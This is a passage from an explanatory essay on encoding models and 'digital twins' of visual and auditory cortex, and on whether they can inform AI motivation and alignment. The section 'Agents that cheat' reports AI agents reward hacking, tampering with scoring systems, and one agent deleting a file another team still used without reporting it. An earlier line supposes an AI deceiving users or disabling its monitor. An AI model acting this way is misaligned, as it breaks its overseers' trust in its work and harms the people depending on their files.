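Adversarial training can make networks more like the visual cortex without any neural data, as the V4 studies suggested. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reports that adversarially trained networks predict V1 and V2 responses significantly better than networks with standard training. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found that robust networks also prefer spatial frequencies closer to those macaque V1 neurons prefer.

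These results don't show that making a network more brain-like is a good way to make it robust. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) examined 118 vision models. According to a summary in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), it found that more human-like models tend to resist adversarial attack better, but that the result depends on how one measures likeness.

### Where adversarial training stands

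Most of these studies compare their networks mainly with undefended ones, a weakness noted in the roadmap. For example, *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022) tried another way of matching neural data and again reported gains over networks trained without that data.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared 186 networks from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table gives averages for three of its four tests.

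| Images | Largest change allowed | Defended networks, clean images | Defended networks, under attack | Best ordinary network, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 levels | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network scored 75.3% under attack and 93.6% on clean images. Defended networks still make far more mistakes on clean images than ordinary ones do. Older or smaller designs account for part of that gap. When compared with ordinary networks of the same or similar design, defended CIFAR-10 networks lost an average of 7.6 percentage points on clean images instead of 12. The leaderboard's newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so the table may miss more recent progress.

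By then, progress on this test was already slow and required a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the record from 71% to 74% by training on 300 million synthetic images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Extrapolating from networks of many sizes, they estimated that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The estimate assumes current methods, so it is a reason to look for better ones.

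In a small test, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images. The other 10% no longer matched their labels, so the gap between the best defences and people is nearer 15 points than 25.

Adversarial training has a more serious weakness against unexpected attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark of 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case, their accuracy fell below random guessing. Li and colleagues' argument for brain data is most plausible here, because a brain has to cope with many kinds of change at once. To test the argument, researchers would need to train two groups of networks adversarially, give only one group brain data, and compare them on attacks that were not used in training either group.

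The best current estimate of what brain data could add to adversarial training comes from simulations by Mineault and colleagues, in which combining the two methods improved accuracy by at most one percentage point. They calculate that roughly doubling the computation used for training would give the same improvement. A gain of that size could be worth having for the largest networks if it carried over to them, but the simulations used a toy dataset and a teacher whose every response the researchers could read without noise.

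## Digital twins of human sensory cortex

Shao and colleagues guided vision networks with human brain scans, and their results are the best evidence so far that the content of brain data can make such networks harder to fool. Human data is also attractive for AI safety because people can read, talk and report what they see. But researchers can almost never record single neurons in a healthy person, so models of human cortex predict much coarser signals than digital twins of mouse and monkey cortex do.

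### What researchers can measure in people

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood. When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, oxygenated blood flows in, and the signal peaks about five seconds later. Each measurement therefore averages activity over several seconds and over all the neurons in a voxel, which is a couple of millimetres across and holds tens of thousands of neurons or more. Scanners with a 7-tesla magnet (7T) resolve finer detail than the more common 3-tesla machines.

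Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the tiny magnetic fields that currents in neurons produce outside the head. It tracks activity millisecond by millisecond, but only large groups of cells acting together produce a detectable field. Many different arrangements of active cells also produce nearly the same field, so researchers can time brain activity much more precisely than they can locate it.

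Electrodes inside the brain give both. Doctors implant them in some people with severe epilepsy to find where seizures start, and patients can volunteer for experiments while in hospital. Each contact usually picks up the combined activity of many nearby neurons, though very fine wires can isolate single cells. But doctors choose the sites for medical reasons, so a patient may have no contacts in visual cortex, and some of the recorded tissue may be diseased.

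A model that predicts any of these signals from a stimulus is usually called an encoding model. In its simplest form, it is the same for all three:

*y*(*t*) = Σ *h*(*t* − *τ*)·*w*(*τ*)

Here *y*(*t*) is the signal from one voxel, sensor or electrode, *h* is a list of stimulus features, usually from a pretrained AI network, and *w*(*τ*) is the list of weights for features that appeared *τ* earlier. The delays *τ* cover several seconds for fMRI and tens or hundreds of milliseconds for MEG and electrodes. With electrodes, *y* is often the strength of fast voltage fluctuations, which rises when nearby neurons fire more.

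Suppose a voxel's weights for a flash of light are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 at lags of four, five and six seconds. One flash of strength 1 produces a response of 0.3, then 0.5, then 0.2. Two flashes of strength 0.5, a tenth of a second apart, produce almost the same response, so this voxel's response can't be used to determine whether the person saw one flash or two, whatever the model. An electrode in the right place might show a separate peak for each flash.

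For still photographs, researchers usually reduce each voxel's response to one number per picture, and the formula becomes *y* = *h*·*w*. Much of this work uses the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), for which eight people each viewed about 10,000 photographs up to three times in a 7T scanner. *Beyond Grid-Locked Voxels* (2025) uses a more flexible model than this formula but follows the usual procedure. It trains a model for each person on about 9,000 photographs that only that person saw, then, for each voxel, correlates the predicted and measured responses to about 1,000 other photographs.

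Electrode data is harder to pool because no two patients have contacts in the same places. More hours of recording also seem to help slowly. With iBrain, fourteen times as much recording brought only a small improvement.

### TRIBE v2

In March 2026, Meta released TRIBE v2, which predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and language across the whole cortex. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls it "a digital twin of human neural activity" and mentions data from more than 700 volunteers. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full total as 1,118 hours of fMRI from 720 people.

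The model's main training used 452 hours of data from 25 people, and its tests used data from the other 695. Four of the 25, who watched six seasons of *Friends* and four films in the scanner, supplied 59% of the training hours.

TRIBE v2 has a borrowed core, as most monkey twins do, with a trained network on top:

1. Three frozen AI networks turn the stimulus into features twice a second. V-JEPA 2 processes the last four seconds of video, Wav2Vec-BERT processes the sound, and the language model Llama 3.2 processes each spoken word along with the 1,024 words before it.
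2. The model compresses each network's features to 384 numbers and joins them into a list of 1,152.
3. An eight-layer transformer combines these lists over a window of 100 seconds.
4. A separate linear readout for each person converts the result into one prediction a second for 20,484 points on the cortex and 8,802 voxels in deeper structures, such as the amygdala and hippocampus.

During training, the researchers randomly blanked out the video, sound or text so that the model would also work for silent films and podcasts. A tenth of the time, they replaced the personal readout with a shared one, which learned to predict a typical person's brain responses. The model's sound features for any moment also draw on later sound, which a listener's brain can't do.

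Accuracy looks low in absolute terms. An earlier version of TRIBE v2 won the 2025 Algonauts competition, in which 263 teams predicted brain responses to unfamiliar films. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.215 with the measured responses and so explained less than 5% of the variance, although the score averages over the whole cortex and the measurements include noise that no model could predict. On every dataset, TRIBE v2 was more accurate than a linear model given the same features. Its accuracy kept rising with more training data, by about the same amount for each doubling of the hours. Its predictions for the deeper structures were a third to a half as accurate as those for the cortex.

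D'Ascoli and colleagues used the shared readout to predict the average response of groups of people the model was not trained on. They report that the predictions were closer to each group's average than most individual members' scans were. The best result came from 7T scans of 176 people watching films, where the predictions' correlation with the group average was near 0.4, about twice that of the median person.

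This reflects scanner noise as much as the model. If every scan is a shared response plus independent noise and individual differences, a median correlation of 0.2 implies that only about 4.5% of one person's signal is shared. Averaging 176 people removes most of the noise and individual differences, so the shared response makes up nearly 90% of the average. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variance in that average, or less than a fifth of the shared response. The estimate is rough because it treats all brain regions alike, but it suggests that models could improve considerably.

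To predict individuals, the researchers fine-tuned the model on half of each person's data, which was an hour at most. It then scored two to four times higher than a linear model trained from scratch on the same person. Similarly, models of new mice needed much less recording time when they started from a pretrained core.

### Classic experiments on a simulated brain

d'Ascoli and colleagues then repeated some well-known brain-scanning experiments on the model, using the shared readout, and compared the results with scans from the Individual Brain Charting project. When they flashed pictures for one second every eight seconds, the predicted responses picked out the regions that specialise in faces, places, bodies and written words. Speech activated the expected language areas. Sentences about emotional pain, compared with physical pain, activated the temporo-parietal junction, a region involved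 in thinking about other minds. Whole sentences produced a stronger bias towards the left hemisphere than lists of words did, and complicated sentences activated Broca's area more than simple ones.

It's impressive that one model gets all of these right without training on the experiments. But the researchers already knew the findings, and some tests were easier than others. The original film for one speech test was unavailable, so the team used clips from the collection that had supplied most of the training data. Nobody has yet used the model to predict a surprising result and then confirmed it in a scanner, which would be better evidence that the model can replace some experiments.

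The model also lacks some basic properties of sensory cortex. V1 contains a map of the visual scene, in which neighbouring patches respond to neighbouring places and each hemisphere handles the opposite side. Primary auditory cortex has a similar map of pitch. In *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, Strawa (2026) looked for both maps in TRIBE v2 using the standard stimuli: rotating wedges, expanding rings, flicker on one side of the screen, moving dots and sweeping tones. To check the analysis, Strawa ran it on two artificial stand-ins, one with the maps built in and one without.

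| Test | TRIBE v2 | Stand-in with maps | Stand-in without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1's preference for the opposite side of the scene (effect size) | 0.05 | 2.73 | 0.01 |
| Match between fitted and standard maps of visual angle (correlation) | −0.02 | 0.997 | −0.01 |
| Spread of preferred pitch in auditory cortex (octaves) | 0.14 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Preference for moving dots in the motion area, MT+ (effect size) | 4.31 | 3.95 | 3.90 |

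The visual map is missing because the builders averaged V-JEPA 2's features over the whole frame to save memory, which discards information about where things are. They expected this to hurt predictions in early visual areas. The missing pitch map is harder to explain because the sound features aren't averaged this way. Strawa suggests that the training audio, mostly speech and film sound, may be responsible.

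One of the controls shows how the choice of stimulus can mislead researchers who run experiments on a model. In the default test, TRIBE v2 showed no map of distance from the centre of gaze (a correlation of −0.13 with the standard map). When Strawa doubled the size of the rings, the correlation rose to 0.76 and was highly significant. It also rose with smaller rings. A researcher who had tried only the large rings would have reported a map, but the result probably reflects crude properties of the picture, such as how close a ring comes to the edge of the frame.

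TRIBE v2's lack of a visual map seriously limits its use for work on robustness. Attacks on vision networks make specific changes at specific places in an image, but the model's predictions for V1 hardly depend on whether something appears on the left or the right. The model may be useful for studying which kinds of content activate a region, but it is poorly suited to finding the image changes that disturb early vision.

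### Noema and experiments that change the brain

Adeli (2026), in *Noema*, describes a model from December 2026 that uses a single transformer for several tasks. It can predict the brain's response to an image, fill in the activity of some regions from the image and the activity of others, and infer what a person was viewing from their brain activity. Adeli trained it separately on two 7T datasets, and it scored higher than the other models tested at predicting responses and at filling in activity when given the image.

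Noema can also simulate an intervention. A researcher gives it an image, changes the activity it predicts for one region, and sees how its predictions for the other regions change. Doing this in a person would require stimulating the brain, so a reliable simulation would be useful.

Adeli tested the simulated interventions against the natural variation in a person's responses to repeated viewings of the same image. Responses in some brain regions tend to rise and fall together across viewings, and the simulated interventions reproduced these correlations better than ridge regression, a standard linear method, did when perturbed in the same way.

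This is a sensible first check, but it doesn't test cause and effect. Suppose regions A and B both become more active when a person is alert, and neither influences the other. If B typically rises by 0.8 whenever A rises by 1, a model that fits the recordings well will predict that pushing A up by 1 raises B by 0.8. But stimulating A in a real brain would not change B's activity. *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (2026) shows with simulated brain activity that a model can reproduce the activity it was fitted to and still wrongly predict the response to a new input. The next step would be to compare Noema's predictions with the effects of stimulating a region magnetically from outside the head, or through electrodes already implanted in patients.

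### Unfamiliar images and closed loops in people

Most tests of human encoding models use photographs much like those in training. To test models on less familiar images, *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* (Gifford and colleagues, 2025) provides new scans of the eight NSD participants viewing 284 artificial images. Participants kept their eyes on the centre of the screen and performed two tasks, so the conditions were much more controlled than in the Algonauts films, where people looked wherever they liked. Because the participants are the same, researchers can test an existing model of a person's brain on the new images without refitting it. Such tests revealed the differences between models mentioned earlier.

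Without such recordings, a claim of generalization can be close to circular. *MindSimulator* (2025) generated brain responses to images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which no one had viewed in the scanner. Its builders tested the responses by turning them back into pictures, which mostly had the right content. The simulated activity therefore contained information about the image, which is unsurprising because the model had the image as input. This doesn't show that a person's brain would respond the same way.

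Closed loops avoid this problem, and researchers have run several in people. For *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), a team designed images to activate five regions, from V3, an early visual area, to regions that respond most to faces, bodies and scenes. They then scanned two participants viewing the images. In each participant, four of the five regions responded most strongly to the images designed for them. The team also designed images using the average predictions for four people and showed these to four others, whose target regions responded about as strongly.

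The transfer to new people is interesting because the mouse and monkey loops tested images on the animals whose neurons had guided the design. The transfer probably works because a whole region is a broad target. The images for the face region contained recognisable parts of faces, so an experimenter who knew the literature could have chosen effective pictures without a model. To show that the model adds something, the method would have to outperform the best available photographs, as Walker and Sinz required in mice.

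Other teams have run similar tests. Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* includes an experiment in which people were scanned while viewing images from BrainDiVE, which uses an encoding model to steer an image generator towards images predicted to activate a chosen brain region. For *Personalized visual encoding model construction with small data*, researchers scanned six people twice, about four months apart. The first session used 240 photographs and 240 synthetic images, and the second used a different set for each person. This design can show whether a model has captured an individual's brain responses or only the average person's.

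The closed loop most relevant to interpretability uses language. Microsoft's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* describes generative causal testing, which tests a short explanation of what a brain area responds to. A language model writes new stories that should activate the area if the explanation is right, and people hear them in the scanner. The researchers confirmed several known preferences, distinguished neighbouring place-processing regions that others had treated as interchangeable, and found small patches of prefrontal cortex that respond to dialogue, clock times or measurements.

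*Letting the neural code speak* does not include this step, so its descriptions of monkey neurons were not tested on monkeys. The step still leaves some ambiguity, because a story full of clock times is also full of numbers and schedules. A strong response therefore supports the explanation without ruling out similar ones. Stories that mention numbers but not times would help to separate them.

### Two projects with nearly the same name

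The Stanford Digital Brain Project, announced on 2 November 2026, aims to record about 14,000 hours from roughly 100 people over five years. The Transmitter reports that the venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary are funding it, with additional money from Clara Wu Tsai, and that Stanford would not disclose the amount. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reports that, as of 11 November, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit anyone.

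That would be about 31 times as much data as TRIBE v2's main training set. Each participant would contribute 140 hours, split between 7T fMRI and wearable MEG. If the split is even, each will spend about 70 hours in the MRI scanner, roughly the same as the four *Friends* viewers. The improvement would come from many more people scanned for that long, better scanners and a second kind of signal.

Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) lists ten campaigns, each adding a new area of mental life. In the first, participants will watch scenes with sound, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. The project's boldest hypothesis, "super-resolution", is that a model required to match fMRI, MEG and behaviour together will capture finer detail than any of them, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings".

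There is good reason to doubt that a model built from brain scans and behaviour would reproduce the activity of single neurons. If two neurons in a voxel fire 10 and 2 spikes, the voxel's average is the same as if both fire 6. MEG adds timing, but it also sums over many cells, so it can't identify which neuron fired. Behaviour helps distinguish firing patterns only where they lead to different actions. A model might still predict single neurons correctly from general principles, much as image-recognition networks resemble V1 without any brain data, but then the detail would come from those principles and not from the scans. Researchers could test this by comparing the finished model with recordings from implanted electrodes. The model is more likely to be accurate at the scale of small patches of cortex.

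Meta funds the Digital Brain Project, a separate effort coordinated by a Paris hospital. Rothschild Hospital Foundation's *The Digital Brain Project* (2026) announced nine teams, chosen from 58 applications, that will each receive up to $500,000 to collect data. An expansion has since brought the budget to $15 million. Participants will play games and solve problems inside MRI or MEG scanners, and the project will publicly release the anonymised data and the resulting models. Games may correct one of the main weaknesses of current human and animal twins, which is that they treat the brain as a passive observer. d'Ascoli and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of TRIBE v2.

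Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, whose work on images that make models disagree was discussed earlier, has one of the nine teams. His team will use 7T fMRI to study vision with partners at Western University and the University of Glasgow, according to Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Grant from Meta for the Digital Brain Project* (2026).

### Whether these models are twins

Images for which models predict different responses would help distinguish human encoding models, because ordinary tests barely separate them. The top five entries in the Algonauts competition scored between 0.206 and 0.215, while a single model's score typically varied from about 0.17 to 0.24 across participants. Gokce, AlKhamissi and Schrimpf built *MIRAGE* (2026) around a different AI network from those in TRIBE v2 and chose among its layers differently, and they also report state-of-the-art accuracy. *StimFlow* (2026) generates varied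 responses to an image, whereas most models give one fixed response, and it also identifies the regions for people, places and food. McNeal and Ratan Murty's models were also about equally accurate but responded differently to invisible image changes.

This problem is worse for voxels than for single neurons because a voxel's signal averages over many neurons. A voxel in which half the neurons respond only to faces and half only to houses can have the same average response to every picture as one in which every neuron responds moderately to both. A model could predict both voxels perfectly and contain no information about which arrangement each has, though the difference would matter a great deal to an engineer who wanted to copy the code.

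A model that predicts how small patches of a brain respond to new stimuli counts as a digital twin under the broad definition used for animals. *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*, by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, uses a stricter definition, under which a digital twin represents a specific individual and stays connected to that person's brain through data. TRIBE v2's simulated experiments don't meet this standard because they use a readout for a typical person. The NSD models come closer because researchers fitted each one to a single person and have scanned the same people again. "Encoding model" is a more accurate name for nearly all of this work.

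These models could still help AI safety in ways that animal twins can't, most clearly with language. Many of the features that researchers want to explain in language models involve things like clock times or dialogue, and explanations of these can't be tested in monkeys. Researchers could test a method for explaining such features with generative causal testing in people, in addition to the usual tests on the language model. The result would apply to a patch of cortex rather than a neuron, but the method would have to produce a prediction that could fail.

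People can also say what they perceive, so researchers can collect their reports as well as measure their neural responses. Gaziv and colleagues could shift a monkey's neural activity but did not know whether the picture looked different to the animal. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) used the NSD participants' own arrangements of 100 photographs by similarity to fine-tune encoding models already fitted to each person's scans.

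Engineers who want an AI system to anticipate how people will perceive something can train it directly on human judgements, which cost far less than hours in a 7T scanner. Brain data would have to produce better results to justify the extra cost. The networks guided by human scans suggest it might, but Shao and colleagues did not compare them with networks trained on human judgements that cost as much to collect.

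## Whether models of sensory cortex say anything about motivation or values

The most serious worries about AI alignment concern the goals a system pursues, and nothing in a sensory twin represents a goal. Work on twins could therefore succeed completely without addressing those worries. If researchers used a perfect twin of human visual cortex to build an AI system that saw exactly as people do, that system could still deceive its users or switch off the software that monitors it.

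### Agents that cheat

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what the task was for. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents do this. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

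The agent may have known the file was in use, or it may never have checked. Better vision wouldn't have helped in either case, because the agent was careless or had the wrong priorities. Gray Swan also counts tampering with the scoring system as cheating, and an agent that does this has probably understood the system fairly well. The rates differ by a factor of almost 80 among models that can all read files and run commands, which suggests that training matters much more here than perception.

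### The learning and steering parts of the brain

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a theory of the brain that would explain why models of cortex leave out motivation. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems* (2026), he divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are random early in life and become useful only through experience. The steering part is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and carries out genetically encoded instructions that evolved, such as getting goosebumps when cold.

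The steering part also sends the learning part reward signals, which determine what it learns to do. The same learning algorithm can master chess or Go, depending on what its programmers reward. Byrnes suggests that the human and squirrel cortex likewise learn in roughly similar ways, but the human brainstem might reward social status while the squirrel's rewards burying nuts. He admits this is oversimplified.

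In this theory, the brain has two separate systems for processing vision. A mouse runs from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a diving bird. To wire a detector for that shape to an escape circuit, genes have to specify which cells make up the detector. They can't do this in the visual cortex, because its neurons learn their preferences from experience, so no one could predict which of them will respond to the shape. Byrnes therefore argues that inborn reactions need their own visual processor, the superior colliculus in the midbrain. If he is right, a twin of mouse V1 models the system that does not contain the mouse's inborn fears. The twin of retinal nerve endings in the superior colliculus, described earlier, comes closer, but it models the signals arriving from the eye and not what the colliculus does with them.

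Byrnes's central claim is that "all motivations come ultimately from the Steering Subsystem, no exceptions". He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can correctly answer questions about honour and justice but don't feel moved by either. This is decent evidence that someone can be intelligent without wishing to behave ethically. It is weaker evidence for his anatomical claim, because it doesn't show that whatever sociopaths lack is in the hypothalamus or brainstem.

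Jeff Hawkins, who also models AI on the cortex, accepts a similar division but finds it reassuring. As Byrnes paraphrases him, a cortex alone has no goals and is no more dangerous than a map on a table. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex alone. Similarly, a digital twin has no goals, but an AI agent that uses its representations will also have goals from another source.

The theory is about brains and future AI systems that learn as brains do. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* says its main thesis is that such systems will have explicit reward functions, whose design will be critical for alignment. It doesn't follow that today's language models are divided in the same way. The motivation objection doesn't depend on this, since the agents in Gray Swan's tests cheated whatever their internal structure.

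### Does the neuroscience support the division?

Some recent anatomical evidence fits Byrnes's picture. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) notes that deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. It proposes that the learning part grew by repeating similar modules, while the steering part grew by adding specialised cells. However, these deep structures also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which might require many cell types even if not every human motive begins there.

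The theory also resembles the discredited "triune brain" model, in which a rational cortex sits on top of an emotional brain and a reptilian one. Byrnes rejects that model, particularly its claim that the layers evolved one after another. He argues that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of the theory's two parts, and that even fruit flies send smell signals along separate routes to a structure that learns and a structure for inborn responses.

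The boundary is less sharp than the two labels make it sound. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which favours the division, accepts that the cortex has some structure before it learns anything and that the steering circuits can change a little with experience.

Songbirds are harder to reconcile with Byrnes's view. Mineault and colleagues explain that a young bird memorises its tutor's song and compares its own attempts with that memory. Dopamine neurons, which drive learning from reward, fire more when the bird sings better than expected and less when it sings worse. Cortical areas that learned the tutor's song help compute this signal, so in this case the cortex supplies part of the reward. Mineault and colleagues suggest that people may come to value money or beauty in a similar way.

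Byrnes could answer that the urge to imitate a tutor is itself inborn, and his word "ultimately" allows for that. He also says that explicit goals come from inborn drives interacting with learned content, because the steering part has no concept of debt or popularity. The cortex must therefore supply much of the content of a person's goals, even if the motivation starts elsewhere. This gives models of cortex some role in explaining values, but the role belongs mainly to models of the areas that store such concepts, and a twin of V1 would add little.

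### Replies that rest on perception

The roadmap presents sensory twins as a way to make AI more robust, not as a way to give it good values. It covers the brain's drives in a separate chapter on inferring the brain's loss functions, the quantities that a learning system is trained to minimise. This answer is fair within its limits, because a self-driving car that fails to see a child is dangerous whatever its goals. Experiments with the brain-trained vision networks also give it some support, though adversarial training remains the stronger defence.

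Robust perception could help with reward hacking in one situation. If developers reward a cleaning robot whenever a vision network classifies the room as tidy, the robot might learn to arrange the mess so that the network misclassifies it, which amounts to finding an adversarial example. A network that saw as people do would be harder to fool. But the experiments on brain-trained networks tested altered photographs, not agents learning to fool a network, and better perception would not have saved the other team's file.

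In their roadmap, Mineault and colleagues also hope that good models of the senses would help AI systems follow instructions. But they trace misread instructions to a lack of "the primitives of the human mind", such as causality, context and social norms. A twin of V1 or V4 would provide none of these. It might help in narrower cases, as when someone asks a robot for the dark blue cup and it has to tell dark blue from black as that person would. So far, researchers have scored twins on how well they predict neural responses, not on whether they help an AI system do what someone asked.

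### Running and arousal

Defenders of sensory twins can also point out that activity in visual cortex depends on more than what the animal sees, since running and alertness change how its neurons respond. This is their best-supported reply, but also the least informative about motivation.

The Stanford mouse twin can show how arousal changes a response to a picture, but it does not model why the mouse is aroused. A mouse's pupils may widen because it is frightened or because it expects food, which lead to opposite actions. The twin also lost little accuracy when its builders removed the module that handles the animal's state.

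A more informative experiment would record the same neurons in a mouse when it is hungry and when it is well fed, each time showing it a pattern that signals food. If a twin could predict the responses only with hunger as an input, that would be evidence that the value of food affects visual cortex, but it wouldn't show where in the brain that value came from.

### Extending the methods to areas that represent value

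The most ambitious reply is that once researchers have learned to build accurate models of sensory cortex and test them in closed loops, they could do the same for the circuits behind reward and social behaviour. This would address the objection directly, but the obstacles are considerable.

A visual neuron suits this method because the experimenter controls the picture. Rewards, by contrast, depend on the animal's internal state. Mineault and colleagues list several complications:

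- The brain has many separate rewards, including food, water, sleep, affection and social recognition.
- Most of them weaken as the animal gets more, so water stops being rewarding once thirst has gone.
- They change with age and social setting.

A digital twin of a thirst circuit would need thirst as an input, which researchers can at least control. Nobody has a complete list of the inputs for affection or the wish to be fair. The roadmap reports little research on how brains encode such inborn rewards, with songbirds a notable exception.

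One of its proposals is to work out the reward from the activity of dopamine neurons. In the simplest theory, these neurons signal a prediction error,

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(next) − *V*(now)

where *r* is the reward, *V* is how much future reward the animal expects from a situation, and *γ* discounts rewards that come later. Rearranging gives

*r* = *δ* + *V*(now) − *γV*(next)

If *δ* is 1, *V*(now) is 4, *V*(next) is 2 and there is no discounting, the reward is 3. But researchers can't observe *V* directly, so any error in estimating the animal's expectations carries over to the inferred reward. If the true value of *V*(now) is 5, for example, the reward is 4. The roadmap adds that dopamine neurons don't all carry the same signal, and that the signal varies with the animal's state.

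Another problem is that predicting neural responses doesn't reveal what the brain is trying to achieve, even in well-studied areas. Better recordings may not solve this. Mineault and colleagues cite a study of two networks, one trained to predict the next word and the other to translate German into English. Both predicted brain responses to English podcasts equally well, though the listeners spoke only English and clearly weren't translating German. A twin of a reward circuit could likewise predict every neuron's activity and still leave researchers unsure which drive the circuit serves. The roadmap recommends closed-loop experiments to distinguish such possibilities, and these have worked for single neurons in visual cortex.

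Methods for modeling sensory cortex have mostly not yet been shown to work for value. TRIBE v2 predicts activity in some deeper brain structures, but much less accurately than in the cortex. Researchers have had more success tracing the neural circuits behind particular drives in fruit flies and social needs in mice.

According to the roadmap's summary, Byrnes considers the adult cortex too complicated to understand directly and would instead study how it learns and what the steering part of the brain rewards. Researchers could then find the inborn drives behind human social and moral intuitions, edit them, and build them into AI. This approach addresses motivation directly, but it is also still a proposal. Byrnes says nobody yet knows how the brain implements these drives, and the circuits may turn out to be "a frightfully complicated mess".

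### Copying human flaws

Even if researchers learned to copy human motives, they might not like the result. Mineault and colleagues point out that people wage war, favour their own group and rely on mental shortcuts that leave them open to manipulation. A faithful copy of a human brain would probably do the same. Copying an admirable person, such as Gandhi, wouldn't guarantee a better result, because the copy would have different experiences and might turn out differently.

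The proposed answer is to copy the brain selectively, taking robust perception and the capacity for cooperation and leaving the rest. This is fairly easy for sensory cortex, since a model of mouse V1 has no loyalties, ambitions or other motives to pass on, good or bad. A model of sensory cortex could still pass on perceptual weaknesses. A system that saw exactly as people do would be fooled by the same altered photographs that make people mistake one animal for another.

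Choosing which drives to keep is much harder. The wish for status, for example, might make someone helpful in one setting and ruthless in another, so an engineer couldn't simply keep it or delete it. The roadmap suggests screening out aggression and the pursuit of power, and adds that the right values for an AI system may differ from human ones. Both suggestions assume that researchers can tell the drives apart.

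### Slow recordings and fast AI

Even a sound plan may take too long to carry out. At the growth rates given earlier, researchers in five years will be able to record about twice as many neurons at once with electrodes and nine times as many with imaging. By the roadmap's estimate, the computation used for AI doubles every six to ten months, which would multiply it by between 64 and 1,000 over the same period. Growth in recorded neurons and growth in computation aren't directly comparable, but the gap matters because twins improve slowly even when their data grow quickly.

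AI models turn over even faster. The five newest reports that Gray Swan lists are dated between 10 and 18 November 2026 and cover five different models from OpenAI and Google. By comparison, Stanford's project to record from about 100 people will take five years.

Mineault and colleagues accept the problem but say neuroscience could move faster with more money and better coordination. They think the number of neurons recorded with electrodes could double every two years, which would increase it nearly sixfold in five years instead of twofold. They also propose large joint projects for the next seven years, and argue that the resulting tools would benefit neuroscience even if they did little for AI safety. Better AI could speed up some of the work, such as correcting wiring diagrams, but it can't reduce the hours an animal or a person must spend being recorded.

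Researchers can test interpretability methods on existing twins now, but models of the circuits behind social drives need recordings that hardly exist. The work that would best answer the motivation objection is therefore the most likely to come too late. Nobody can confidently forecast when superintelligent AI will arrive. Byrnes expects the brain-like kind in 5 to 25 years, but says it could come sooner or later.
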